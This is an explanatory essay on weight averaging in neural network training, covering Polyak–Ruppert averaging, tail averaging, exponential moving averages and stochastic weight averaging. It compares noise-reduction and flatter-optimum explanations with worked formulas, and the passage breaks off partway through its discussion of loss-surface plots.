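# Why Averaging Weights Helps Neural Network Training: Variance Reduction or Wider Optima

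## Training by noisy steps, and the averages taken of them

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes slightly at each of thousands or millions of steps. An iterate is the full set of weights after a given step. Practitioners usually keep the last iterate and discard the rest. Weight averaging instead takes the mean of several iterates, weight by weight, and uses that mean as the final network. This adds almost no computation, and the resulting network usually does better on new data than the last iterate does.

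Averaging the iterates goes back to work on noisy optimisation by David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990. It became popular in deep learning much later, largely because of *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018). By 2026 it was being used for very large models. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company's 688-billion-parameter language model is a weighted mean of six iterates from the end of pretraining. SK Telecom gives two reasons for averaging: it reduces variance, and the average tends to lie in a flatter region of the loss. Either claim could be true without the other.

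### Stochastic gradient descent

The loss on a training example is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. The training loss $L(w)$ is the mean of these numbers over all $n$ training examples for a network with weights $w$. Its gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A small step in the direction opposite the gradient therefore lowers the loss.

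Computing the exact gradient means running all $n$ examples through the network to take one step. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, explain why this is wasteful. If the training set consists of ten copies of a smaller set, computing the exact gradient takes ten times as much computation as it would on the smaller set and gives the same result. Real data are less neatly repetitive but still contain a good deal of redundancy.

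Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of $B$ examples at each step and uses the gradient of the loss on that batch alone:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\big(\nabla L(w_t) + \xi_t\big).$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and $\xi_t$ is the noise, the difference between the batch's gradient and the exact one. Over many draws the noise averages to zero. Its covariance is $\Sigma(w_t)/B$ in the notation of *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where $\Sigma$ measures how much the gradients of single examples differ. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical size of the noise. Most large models now use AdamW, a relative of SGD that rescales the step for each weight separately, but their gradients also come from random batches.

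The noise does little harm early in training but a lot late. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one weight. Each training example has its own parabola of loss, and the lowest points of these parabolas are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the training loss is lowest at 0. If the weight starts far to the left of −1, every example pulls it to the right, so a step on any batch goes the right way. Once the weight is between −1 and 1, some examples pull left and others pull right, and a step may well go the wrong way. They call this interval the "region of confusion".

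### Why the learning rate usually decays

How far does the weight wander once it is there? Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work this out for a single parabola, $L(w) = \tfrac12 h w^2$, with curvature $h$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The SGD update becomes

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,w_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

The first term shrinks the distance to the minimum and the second adds fresh noise. As long as $0 < \eta h < 2$, the two eventually balance, and the weight fluctuates around 0 with variance $\eta\sigma^2/\big(h(2-\eta h)\big)$. The mean loss then stays above its minimum by $\eta\sigma^2/\big(2(2-\eta h)\big)$. Neither expression depends on time, so training for longer at the same learning rate does not help.

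A smaller learning rate reduces the excess loss but slows training. With $h = \sigma = 1$, lowering $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the excess loss from about 0.026 to about 0.0025, but SGD then needs about 69 steps instead of about 7 to halve its distance from the minimum. Ideally, the rate would be large at the beginning of training and small at the end.

Learning rate decay shrinks the steps as training proceeds. In a small simulation with noisy gradients, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares a constant rate with one that drops in stages. Over the final 50 steps, the mean loss is 0.2142 with the constant rate and 0.0025 with the decaying one. Language model pretraining mostly uses smoother schedules. Cosine decay lowers the rate along the falling half of a cosine curve. Warmup-stable-decay raises the rate, holds it constant for most of the run, and lowers it over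 roughly the last tenth. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe both schedules in *Anytime Pretraining* and find that a constant rate with weight averaging can come close to a well-tuned cosine schedule.

### Training loss, test error and the shape of the loss

The goal of training is a low expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training examples. A low training loss doesn't guarantee this. Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that stores the answer to every training example and guesses on everything else, which makes no training errors but is useless. Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly, so researchers set some examples aside and measure the loss or the error on those. Test error is the percentage of these held-out examples that the network gets wrong, and test accuracy is the percentage it gets right.

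Training loss and test loss are functions of the same weights and have similar shapes, but the weights that minimise one need not minimise the other. The displacement between the two minima is called the train-test shift.

It helps to picture the training loss of a network with one weight as a curve shaped like a rounded W: two valleys with a hump between them. Near the bottom $w^*$ of either valley the curve is close to a parabola,

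$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12 h\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

where $h$ is the second derivative of the loss at $w^*$. A large $h$ means a narrow valley. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the bottom adds 0.5 to the loss if $h = 100$ and only 0.005 if $h = 1$.

A real network has millions or billions of weights, so the Hessian $H$, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, replaces $h$. The approximation becomes $L(w^*) + \tfrac12 (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*)$. Each eigenvalue of $H$ is the curvature along its eigenvector, which is a direction in weight space. A valley can be steep in a few directions and almost level in the others, so "flat" has no single meaning. Some researchers report the largest eigenvalue, others report the sum of the eigenvalues, and others plot the loss along a random direction to see how fast it rises. Zhou and colleagues use both the largest eigenvalue and random-direction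 plots. These measures can disagree, so any claim about flatness has to specify the measure used.

The valleys themselves are basins. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) complains, fairly, that people often use the word for any area where the loss is lowish. A stricter test is to walk in a straight line from one network to another and watch the loss on the way. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier between networks $w_A$ and $w_B$ of about equal loss, which goes back to Frankle and colleagues in 2020:

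$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)w_A+\lambda w_B\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(w_A)+L(w_B)\big).$$

Two networks are in the same basin if the loss barrier on the straight line between them is near zero. The line must be straight because a curved path of low loss can often connect two networks even when the loss rises along the straight one.

The mean of two networks is the midpoint of the line between them. If both networks are in the same valley of the W, their midpoint is too. But if they are at the bottoms of different valleys, the midpoint is near the top of the hump, and the averaged network would perform very badly. Weight averaging therefore uses iterates from late in a single run, which are likely to share a basin.

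### Kinds of average

Every average in this literature has the form $\bar w = \sum_i a_i w_i$, where the coefficients $a_i$ sum to one. The averages differ in which iterates $w_i$ they include and in the values of the coefficients.

The oldest method is Polyak–Ruppert averaging, which takes the plain mean of all iterates, $\bar w_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t$. Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, traces it from its origins to deep learning and points out that, in practice, the first iterates are far from any good solution and pull the mean towards them.

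Tail averaging leaves out the early iterates and takes the mean of only the last $m$. A common version in deep learning, Latest Weight Averaging, saves an iterate at regular intervals and averages the most recent few in a rolling window. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tried many window lengths on seven tasks, from translation to medical imaging, and found that a window of about 1% of the training run was a good general choice.

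An exponential moving average (EMA) forgets gradually. After each step it moves a little way towards the new iterate:

$$\bar w_t = \beta\,\bar w_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,w_t.$$

In an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, an iterate $k$ steps old has coefficient $(1-\beta)\beta^k$. With $\beta = 0.999$, the default in PyTorch's averaging module (*Source code for torch.optim.swa_utils*), the coefficient halves about every 693 steps. An EMA of any length needs only one extra copy of the weights. EMAs are standard for diffusion models, the networks behind most image generators. Hu and colleagues say developers commonly train these models at a constant learning rate.

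Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), the method of the 2018 paper, takes an equal average of iterates from the last part of training. This average is not new, but SWA collects the iterates in a new way, with a learning rate that is either constant and fairly high or moves up and down in cycles.

In all of these methods, SGD continues from its own latest iterate, not from the average, so the averaging does not affect the training run.

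### The SWA algorithm

Izmailov and colleagues set out the procedure as follows.

1. Train the network in the usual way for all or most of the planned time, and call the result $\hat w$. This is the first entry in the average, so $w_{\text{SWA}} = \hat w$.
2. Carry on with SGD from $\hat w$, at a constant learning rate or a cyclical one. In the cyclical version the rate falls in a straight line from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_2$ over $c$ steps, then jumps straight back to $\alpha_1$.
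3. Collect an iterate $w$ at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data) if the rate is constant, or at the lowest point of every cycle if it is not. If the average already contains $k$ iterates, update it to $(k\,w_{\text{SWA}} + w)/(k+1)$.
4. When training ends, recompute the batch normalisation statistics for $w_{\text{SWA}}$.

The last step, which is easy to forget, is to recompute the statistics stored in any batch normalisation layers. Many image classifiers contain these layers, which subtract the mean of their inputs and divide by the standard deviation. During training, each layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, and keeps running estimates of both for use at test time. Those estimates come from the iterates that SGD passed through, not from the averaged network, whose intermediate values can have quite different means and spreads. One more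 pass over the training data, with the weights fixed, collects fresh statistics. PyTorch has a function for this, and also offers the option of averaging the stored statistics along with the weights. Most language models use kinds of normalisation that store no running statistics, so they do not need this pass.

SWA adds little overhead. It updates its average at most once per epoch, and Izmailov and colleagues estimate that it needs about 10% more memory, since intermediate values take up far more memory during training than the weights do.

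### The results to be explained

The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, and several convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. For each network, Izmailov and colleagues set a training budget, the number of epochs after which conventional SGD stopped improving. The baseline used SGD with a decaying learning rate for the whole budget. SWA trained conventionally for about three quarters of it, then collected iterates at a constant learning rate for the rest. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, given as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

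| Network (budget in epochs) | SGD with decay | SWA, equal budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (200) | 72.55 ± 0.10 | 73.91 ± 0.12 | 74.27 ± 0.25 |
| ResNet-164 (150) | 78.49 ± 0.36 | 79.77 ± 0.17 | 80.35 ± 0.16 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 (200) | 80.82 ± 0.23 | 81.46 ± 0.23 | 82.15 ± 0.27 |

With the same training budget, SWA improves VGG-16 by 1.36 points and ResNet-164 by 1.28, several times the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, the same three networks gain about 0.3 points each. On ImageNet, a far larger dataset, ten epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of an already trained ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 76.97%, though the baseline had ten fewer epochs of training.

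The first two columns of figures differ in both averaging and learning rate. By the end of training, the baseline's learning rate had fallen to 0.0005 for VGG-16 and 0.001 for ResNet-164, while SWA held it at 0.01 and 0.05, respectively. An EMA of conventional SGD did only about as well as SGD itself. Ajroldi and colleagues likewise found consistent but small gains when they added averaging to heavily tuned runs with a decaying learning rate.

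In the 2018 paper, Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 from a random start for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.05. From epoch 140 onwards, they kept an equal average of the weights from the end of each epoch. The individual networks had a test accuracy of about 65%, while the network with the averaged weights reached 81.7%. This was slightly better than the 80.82% that the same architecture reached with a decaying learning rate, though the averaged run trained for 100 more epochs.

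### Two explanations

In the statistical explanation, the last iterate is a good set of weights plus a random displacement caused by the most recent batches. Other late iterates are displaced in other directions, so the displacements largely cancel when the iterates are averaged. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), which describes an image generator, uses this reasoning. Late in training, the scores of neighbouring iterates kept oscillating although their overall ability was about the same, so the paper averages the iterates to suppress whatever is peculiar to a single step.

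In the geometric explanation, a wide region of weight space has low training loss, and SGD at a high learning rate moves around the edge of this region without reaching the middle. The average of points on the edge lies inside. Because the test loss is shifted relative to the training loss, a network at the edge may fall outside the region where test loss is low, while a central one has a margin in every direction. Izmailov and colleagues put this explanation in their title and supported it by measuring how fast the loss rises around each solution.

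## The statistical explanation: averaging cancels noise in the last iterate

### What Ruppert, Polyak and Juditsky proved

The statistical explanation is older than deep learning and comes with a theorem. The problem behind it was how fast to shrink the learning rate. A standard choice was $c/t$ at step $t$, for some constant $c$. Take a single weight with loss $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$. (Hessian eigenvalues usually go by $\lambda$, so let $\lambda$ replace $h$ for the curvature, and let $\alpha$ replace $\eta$ for the learning rate.) After $n$ steps the last iterate has a variance of about

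$$\frac{c^2\sigma^2}{(2c\lambda-1)\,n},$$

provided that $c\lambda$ is above ½. The best choice is $c = 1/\lambda$, which gives $\sigma^2/(n\lambda^2)$. But nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, and guessing too low is expensive: with $c$ below $1/(2\lambda)$, the variance shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. With many weights, a single $c$ also has to suit every curvature at once.

Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak with Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, avoided this problem by letting the learning rate shrink more slowly, as $t^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between ½ and 1, and returning the mean of the iterates. The slower decay makes the individual iterates noisier, but not their mean. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) gives the result as a central limit theorem. As $n$ grows, $\sqrt n\,(\bar w_n - w^*)$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $H^{-1}\Sigma H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian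 at the minimum $w^*$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the gradient noise. For one weight, this gives the mean a variance of $\sigma^2/(n\lambda^2)$, the same as with the ideal $c$, without needing to know $\lambda$.

That is also about as good as any method can do. Jain, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Parallelizing Stochastic Gradient Descent for Least Squares Regression*, explain that under certain regularity conditions the averaged weights have the same limiting distribution as the weights that best fit all $n$ examples at once. A single pass through the examples with averaging is therefore eventually as accurate as fitting them all together. Bottou and colleagues add that averaging removes the harm done by ill-conditioning, where the loss curves far more in some directions than in others.

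The theorem makes strong assumptions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning its curvature stays above some positive value in every direction, so it has only one minimum. The noise must average to zero at each step, regardless of the earlier steps. The result also describes only the limit of infinitely many steps. A neural network's loss has many minima, some nearly flat in many directions, so the theorem applies at best late in training, inside one basin where the loss is roughly quadratic.

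The average can also take many steps to approach its limiting normal distribution. Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Inference Complexity for Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study a smooth, strongly convex loss with one weight. Even with the best exponent, $\gamma = 3/4$, the discrepancy between the average's distribution and the normal one shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. The chance of a large error matters as well as variance. *Concentration of General Stochastic Approximation Under Heavy-Tailed Markovian Noise* (2026) finds that large errors can be considerably more likely with averaging than for the last iterate of a run whose learning rate falls as $1/t$. This is worst when some random steps move the weights further from the solution, and the paper suggests that averaging may be a bad choice in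 that case.

### One weight, worked in full

SWA keeps the learning rate constant, so the relevant case is the earlier one of SGD on a single parabola at a fixed rate. In the present notation the update is $w_{t+1} = r\,w_t - \alpha\,\xi_t$ with $r = 1-\alpha\lambda$. Let $\alpha\lambda$ be between 0 and 1, and the noise terms $\xi_t$ independent. Once the process has settled down, the variance $v$ of the last iterate satisfies $v = r^2v + \alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives the formula from before:

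$$v = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\lambda(2-\alpha\lambda)}.$$

For the average, rewrite the update as $w_{t+1}-w_t = -\alpha\lambda w_t - \alpha\xi_t$ and add it up over $n$ steps. Everything on the left cancels except $w_n - w_0$. Solving for the mean gives

$$\bar w = \frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} w_t = \frac{w_0-w_n}{\alpha\lambda n} \;-\; \frac1\lambda\cdot\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\xi_t .$$

The second term is the mean of $n$ independent noise terms divided by $\lambda$, so its variance is $\sigma^2/(n\lambda^2)$, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. One noise term $\xi$ initially moves the weight by $-\alpha\xi$, and this displacement is multiplied by $r$ at each later step. The displacements over all later iterates sum to $-\alpha\xi(1+r+r^2+\dots) = -\xi/\lambda$. A higher learning rate makes the initial displacement larger but also makes it decay faster, and the two effects cancel exactly.

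The first term is small only if $\alpha\lambda n$ is large. For shorter runs it is better to use the exact variance. Two iterates $k$ steps apart have correlation $r^k$, so if the run starts from the settled state,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar w) = \frac vn\left[\frac{1+r}{1-r} - \frac{2r(1-r^n)}{n(1-r)^2}\right].$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 1000$, we can compare one steep and one flat direction by their mean excess loss, which is $\lambda/2$ times the variance.

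| | Steep, $\lambda = 1$ | Flat, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the last iterate | 0.053 | 5.0 |
| Variance of the average | 0.00099 | 3.7 |
| Excess loss of the last iterate | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Excess loss of the average | 0.0005 | 0.018 |
| Independent iterates that would give the same variance | 53 | 1.4 |

The last iterate has about as much excess loss in the flat direction as in the steep one, because its variance is a hundred times larger in the flat direction but each unit of variance adds a hundredth as much loss. Averaging removes 98% of the excess loss in the steep direction and only about a quarter of it in the flat one.

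The reason is the correlation between iterates. In the steep direction it halves about every 7 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps contains many nearly independent positions. In the flat direction it takes 693 steps to halve, so the 1,000 iterates mostly repeat the same displacement. The limiting formula $\sigma^2/(n\lambda^2)$ would give a variance of 10 there, twice that of a single iterate, so 1,000 steps is far too few for the formula to apply. With 100,000 steps, averaging would reduce the variance in the flat direction by about the same factor as it does in the steep direction with 1,000. Bottou and colleagues' remark about ill-conditioning is therefore right in the limit but can be badly wrong for a run of realistic length.

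How much averaging reduces the total excess loss depends on how the noise is distributed across directions. A network has many directions, but in linear regression each can be analyzed separately, because the expected loss depends only on the variance of the weights along each eigenvector of the Hessian (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025). With equal noise in the table's two directions, averaging removes 63% of the total excess loss. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, as it is in linear regression when the only errors are random errors in the labels, the flat direction contributes very little excess loss even before averaging, and averaging removes 97% of the total.

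*When Momentum Helps Polyak--Ruppert Averaging* (2026) considers the opposite case, on a quadratic loss whose steepest direction is $\kappa$ times as curved as its flattest. Moving the same amount of noise from the steepest direction to the flattest increases the noise-induced error of the averaged weights by a factor that approaches $\kappa^2$, as the $1/\lambda^2$ in the formula implies. In terms of loss the factor is only $\kappa$, because the same distance raises the loss less in a flat direction.

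### The starting point, and averaging only the tail

A run takes time to settle, and the average includes the iterates from before it does. Suppose that the steep weight starts at 10, with its minimum at 0. After 1,000 steps SGD has shrunk the initial distance by a factor of $0.9^{1000}$, so the starting point has a negligible effect on the last iterate. But it still shifts the average by $10/(0.1\times1000) = 0.1$, by the identity above. The square of this error is 0.01, ten times the average's variance due to noise.

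Averaging only the last 500 steps roughly doubles the variance, to 0.002, but it removes the effect of the starting point, so the total squared error falls from 0.011 to 0.002.

Averaging works much less well in the flat direction. After 1,000 steps, the last iterate keeps 37% of the initial distance, while the average over the whole run keeps 63% and the average over the second half keeps 48%. When SGD is still making progress along a direction, any average of past iterates lags behind the latest one. Averaging is therefore better suited to late training, and even then it sets the weights back in directions where they are still making progress.

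Jain and colleagues prove a general version for least-squares regression, in which a linear function of the inputs predicts a label and the loss is half the squared error. Each example is used once. They split the expected excess loss into a bias, which depends on the starting point, and a variance, which comes from the noise. Suppose that SGD runs for $n$ steps on single examples, the average skips the first $s$ iterates, and the label errors are independent of the inputs and have variance $\sigma^2$. Then the excess loss is at most

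$$\frac{2\kappa^2}{(n-s)^2}\,e^{-s/\kappa}\,\big(L(w_0)-L(w^*)\big) \;+\; \frac{4d\sigma^2}{n-s}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, and $\kappa$ is roughly the largest squared length of an input divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With $\kappa = 1000$ and $n = 100{,}000$, averaging from the start multiplies the initial excess loss by at most 0.0002. Skipping the first half reduces that factor to about $10^{-25}$ and only doubles the bound on the variance. The last iterate's bias also shrinks rapidly, but its variance stays too high. Averaging all the iterates gives a variance of the best possible order, but the bias shrinks slowly. The tail average avoids both problems as long as $s$ is well above $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is as large as $n$, the exponential factor hardly reduces the bias.

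The same theorem covers batches of $b$ examples, for which the variance term depends on the product of $b$ and the number of iterates in the average. Averaging ten times as many iterates therefore has the same effect on this term as making the batches ten times larger, as we would expect if averaging works by using more data per estimate.

Averaging can compensate for the noise from a high learning rate only up to a limit, and that limit depends on the noise. Jain and colleagues show that when a linear function cannot fit the data and the errors depend on the inputs, the largest learning rate that keeps the variance optimal can be lower by a factor of about $d$.

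An EMA avoids choosing $s$, since early iterates fade from it automatically. Its variance in the one-weight model, once everything has settled, is

$$v\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta r}{1-\beta r},$$

which is below $v$ whenever $r<1$. With $\beta = 0.999$ it comes to 0.0005 in the steep direction and 2.5 in the flat one. Li and Gu (2025), in *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average*, prove the corresponding result for high-dimensional linear regression, where the variance error with an EMA is always smaller than that of SGD without averaging. The EMA's trace of the starting point also shrinks exponentially, at the slower of the two rates $\beta$ and $r$, and not merely as $1/n$.

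### Noise that depends on where the iterates are

In the classical model, a higher learning rate does not make the average less noisy. In the flat direction, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 increases the variance of the average from 3.7 to 9.0, because the variance gets closer to its limit of 10 within 1,000 steps. The higher rate does reduce bias, cutting the share of the initial distance left in the last iterate after those steps from 37% to 0.004%. High rates therefore help the iterates approach the optimum faster, with a tolerable amount of noise in the average.

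Granziol, Baskerville and colleagues (2024), in *Iterate Averaging in the Quest for Best Test Error*, argue for a stronger connection. They model the difference between the loss on a batch and the true loss (the expected loss on new data) as a Gaussian process over weight space, which is a random function whose values are similar at nearby points and close to independent at distant ones. The error in the gradient then depends on where SGD computes it. Two iterates that are close together have nearly the same error, so averaging them cancels very little of it.

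The identity for $\bar w$ shows how much this matters. For a long run, the average is $-1/\lambda$ times the mean of the noise terms, whether or not they are independent. If every pair of noise terms has correlation $c$, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda^2}\left(c+\frac{1-c}{n}\right).$$

With $c = 0.1$ and $n = 1000$ this is about 0.1 in the steep direction, a hundred times the value for independent noise. Adding more iterates is no use, because the part that they all share does not shrink. (Some of the formulas in the paper have $\lambda$ where this one has $\lambda^2$. The square is right for the variance of the weights, and a single power is right for the loss.)

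The only way to get below that floor is to reduce $c$, which means averaging iterates that are further apart. Suppose the correlation at distance $D$ is $e^{-D^2/2\ell^2}$, so that it is 0.61 for iterates a distance $\ell$ apart and 0.01 for iterates $3\ell$ apart. The mean squared distance between two unrelated iterates is $2v$, close to $\alpha\sigma^2/\lambda$ when $\alpha\lambda$ is small, so quadrupling the learning rate about doubles the typical distance. A high learning rate therefore makes the iterates more useful to average, even though each one is worse. This is the first of three conclusions Granziol and colleagues draw from their model, and it fits the 2018 results, where the large gains came from averaging at a high learning rate and an EMA of conventional SGD gained almost nothing.

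Their second conclusion is that averaging less often is justified, and the simple model shows why. In the steep direction, the average of 100 consecutive iterates has a variance of 0.0091. If the 100 iterates are ten steps apart, the variance is 0.0011, hardly more than the 0.00099 from averaging all 1,000 iterates. For a fixed number of saved iterates, it is therefore much better to spread them out. On this view, it makes sense that SWA saves one iterate per epoch.

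The third is that averaging should help adaptive methods, such as AdamW, at least as much as it helps SGD. If their rescaling gives larger steps in flat directions, the weights travel faster there but also become so much noisier that, without averaging, the larger steps would do more harm than good. Suppose the flat direction gets a learning rate of 10, so that $\alpha\lambda$ is 0.1, as in the steep direction. The excess loss of the last iterate then rises from 0.025 to 2.6, and averaging 1,000 iterates reduces it to 0.05.

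Granziol and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea, each combining an adaptive method with iterate averaging, and tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for language modelling. Both did significantly better than SGD, with less tuning and without monitoring a held-out set to decide when to stop. These results are good evidence that the combination works, but weaker evidence for the noise model, since averaging might also help adaptive methods for geometric reasons.

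Regularisation, which discourages large weights or otherwise restrains the fit, is also important in their account. The usual form is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In the quadratic model, weight decay of strength $\rho$ raises the curvature from $\lambda$ to $\lambda+\rho$ in every direction. This can be a large change in the flattest directions. At $\lambda = \rho = 0.01$, it cuts the limiting variance of the average to a quarter, but it also moves the minimum towards zero. The experiments of Granziol and colleagues suggest that suitable regularisation also helps keep the iterates different from each other, whereas on a fixed parabola weight decay would make them more alike. A plausible reason for the discrepancy is that an unregularised network can come to fit every training example almost perfectly. The gradients on all batches are then close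 to zero, so SGD hardly moves and the iterates being averaged are near-copies of one network.

If a network has $P$ directions with similar curvature and noise, the excess loss of the last iterate is $P$ times that of a single direction, so averaging can remove more loss in a larger network. The CIFAR-100 results from 2018 do not follow this pattern. SWA raised accuracy by 1.28 points for ResNet-164, which has fewer than two million weights, and by 0.64 points for Wide ResNet-28-10, which has more than thirty million. This hardly refutes the model, because the networks differ in more than size and the model predicts loss, not accuracy. But the number of weights is evidently a poor guide to the gain from averaging.

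### Averaging as a penalty on large weights

The bias that tail averaging is meant to remove can also be useful. Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, study an average with coefficients proportional to $q^t$ for some $q$ below one. This gives the most weight to the *early* iterates, whereas an EMA gives the most to the latest ones. They prove that in linear regression with a constant learning rate, the expected value of their average approaches the ridge regression solution, up to a known scale factor. Ridge regression minimises the loss plus an L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the squared weights.

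One weight is enough to see why. Let the minimum be at $w^*$ and start from zero. The expected iterate after $t$ steps is $(1-r^t)\,w^*$. Averaging these with coefficients $(1-q)q^t$ gives

$$\left(1-\frac{1-q}{1-qr}\right)w^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\rho}\,w^*, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-q}{\alpha q},$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the minimum of $\tfrac12\lambda(w-w^*)^2+\tfrac12\rho w^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $q = 0.999$, the penalty $\rho$ is about 0.01. The average ends up 99% of the way to $w^*$ in the steep direction and 50% of the way in the flat one. SGD reaches the right value quickly where the loss is steep, so even the early iterates are good there. Where the loss is flat, the early iterates are still near zero and hold the average back.

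Neu and Rosasco also describe this as early stopping at a random time, since their average is the expected result of stopping after a random number of steps. Early stopping is a well-known way to limit overfitting. Their method also lets someone who has saved the iterates of a single run try many penalties afterwards just by changing $q$.

An ordinary L2 penalty always reduces the variance, but an average dominated by early iterates may increase it, because it gives more weight to the early noise. Neu and Rosasco show that some $q$ below one reduces their variance bound if the mean of $1/\lambda$ over all directions is greater than about $\alpha n/2$. With curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and $\alpha = 0.1$, this condition holds for up to about 1,000 steps. For longer runs, or less uneven curvature, they recommend tail averaging.

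Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Obtaining Adjustable Regularization for Free via Iterate Averaging*, point out that the result concerns only the expected average, and the average from an actual run may not be close to its expectation. They bound the deviation and extend the equivalence to changing learning rates, to SGD with rescaled steps or momentum, and, with suitable averaging schemes, to any smooth, strongly convex loss. For linear regression with a fixed penalty and learning rate, their bound on the deviation doesn't shrink as training goes on. This makes sense, since the coefficients fall off geometrically and later iterates add almost nothing. They also tried the method on neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the theory does not apply, and still found an adjustable regularising effect.

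Averaging can therefore improve performance on new data by changing where the weights are on average, even without reducing noise. This probably doesn't carry over very far to SWA, which starts collecting iterates when about three quarters of training is over. In flat directions, its average is therefore held back towards the weights at that point rather than towards zero.

### Better test error without a lower training loss

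The main objection to the statistical explanation is that batch noise is noise around the minimum of the *training* loss. An image classifier trained on CIFAR sees the same 50,000 training images hundreds of times, in batches sampled at random from that fixed set. Cancelling the noise from this sampling should bring the network closer to the training minimum. But Izmailov and colleagues found that SWA can have a lower test error than conventional SGD even though its training loss is higher, which removing batch noise does not explain.

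Granziol and colleagues avoid the objection by measuring noise against the true loss. For a fixed training set, the error in a batch gradient then has two parts: the difference between the batch and the training set, which changes at every step, and the difference between the training set and the true distribution. If averaging cancels some of the second part too, it can reduce test error without reducing training loss.

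Whether averaging cancels the second part of the error depends on how the training loss differs from the true loss. If the training loss is a copy of the true loss shifted sideways by $\Delta$, this part of the error is $-\lambda\Delta$ at every point of weight space. It is then perfectly correlated across iterates, so averaging does not reduce it. The average settles at the training minimum, where the true excess loss is $\tfrac12\lambda\Delta^2$. If the training loss instead differs from the true loss by many small bumps, narrower than the distance between iterates, the error points in different directions at different iterates and averaging cancels much of it. The Gaussian process model allows for this second case by making the errors at distant points nearly independent. That is an assumption about the loss surfaces of real networks, and it does not follow from the algebra of quadratics.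 Lower prediction variance does not support it either, because prediction variance measures the spread of a network's outputs across repeated training runs, not the spread of the iterates within one run.

The objection is much weaker when training passes through the data only once, as in the regression results of Jain and colleagues and in much of language model pretraining. Each batch is then a fresh sample from the true distribution, so the noise is around the minimum of the true loss, and averaging it out directly lowers the expected loss on new data.

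## The geometric explanation: the average lies in a wider region

The geometric explanation can account for a lower test error without a lower training loss. As Izmailov and colleagues present it, the argument has four premises:

1. SGD at a constant or cyclical learning rate stays near the periphery of a region of good weights and never reaches its centre.
2. The average of points on the periphery lies nearer the centre.
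3. The loss rises more slowly around a central point than around a peripheral one.
4. The training and test surfaces are shifted relative to each other, so a point with room around it does better on test data.

Suppose a network has only one weight, and its training loss is close to zero when that weight is between −1 and 1 and high everywhere else. Suppose also that the test loss has the same shape but is shifted 0.3 to the right. A weight of −0.9 then gives a low training loss but a high test loss. A weight of 0 gives a low loss on both, and would do so for any shift of less than 1 in either direction.

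### Where SGD goes and where the average lands

Any three networks define a plane in weight space, so we can plot a two-dimensional slice of the loss surface even for a network with nearly two million weights. Izmailov and colleagues did this on several planes for a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. They evaluated the network at each point of a grid on each plane and drew contour maps of the training loss and the test error.

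One map shows the plane through three networks from a run with a cyclical learning rate. All three are near the edge of the region of low test error, and their average is well inside it. Two more maps show SGD runs that start from a partly trained network, one with a cyclical rate and one with a constant rate. Each uses the plane through the first, middle and last points of its run, and these points are also near the edge of the good region. The cyclical run produces better individual networks, while SGD moves farther at the constant rate. Only three points of each run lie in the plane, so the maps don't show the loss at the others.

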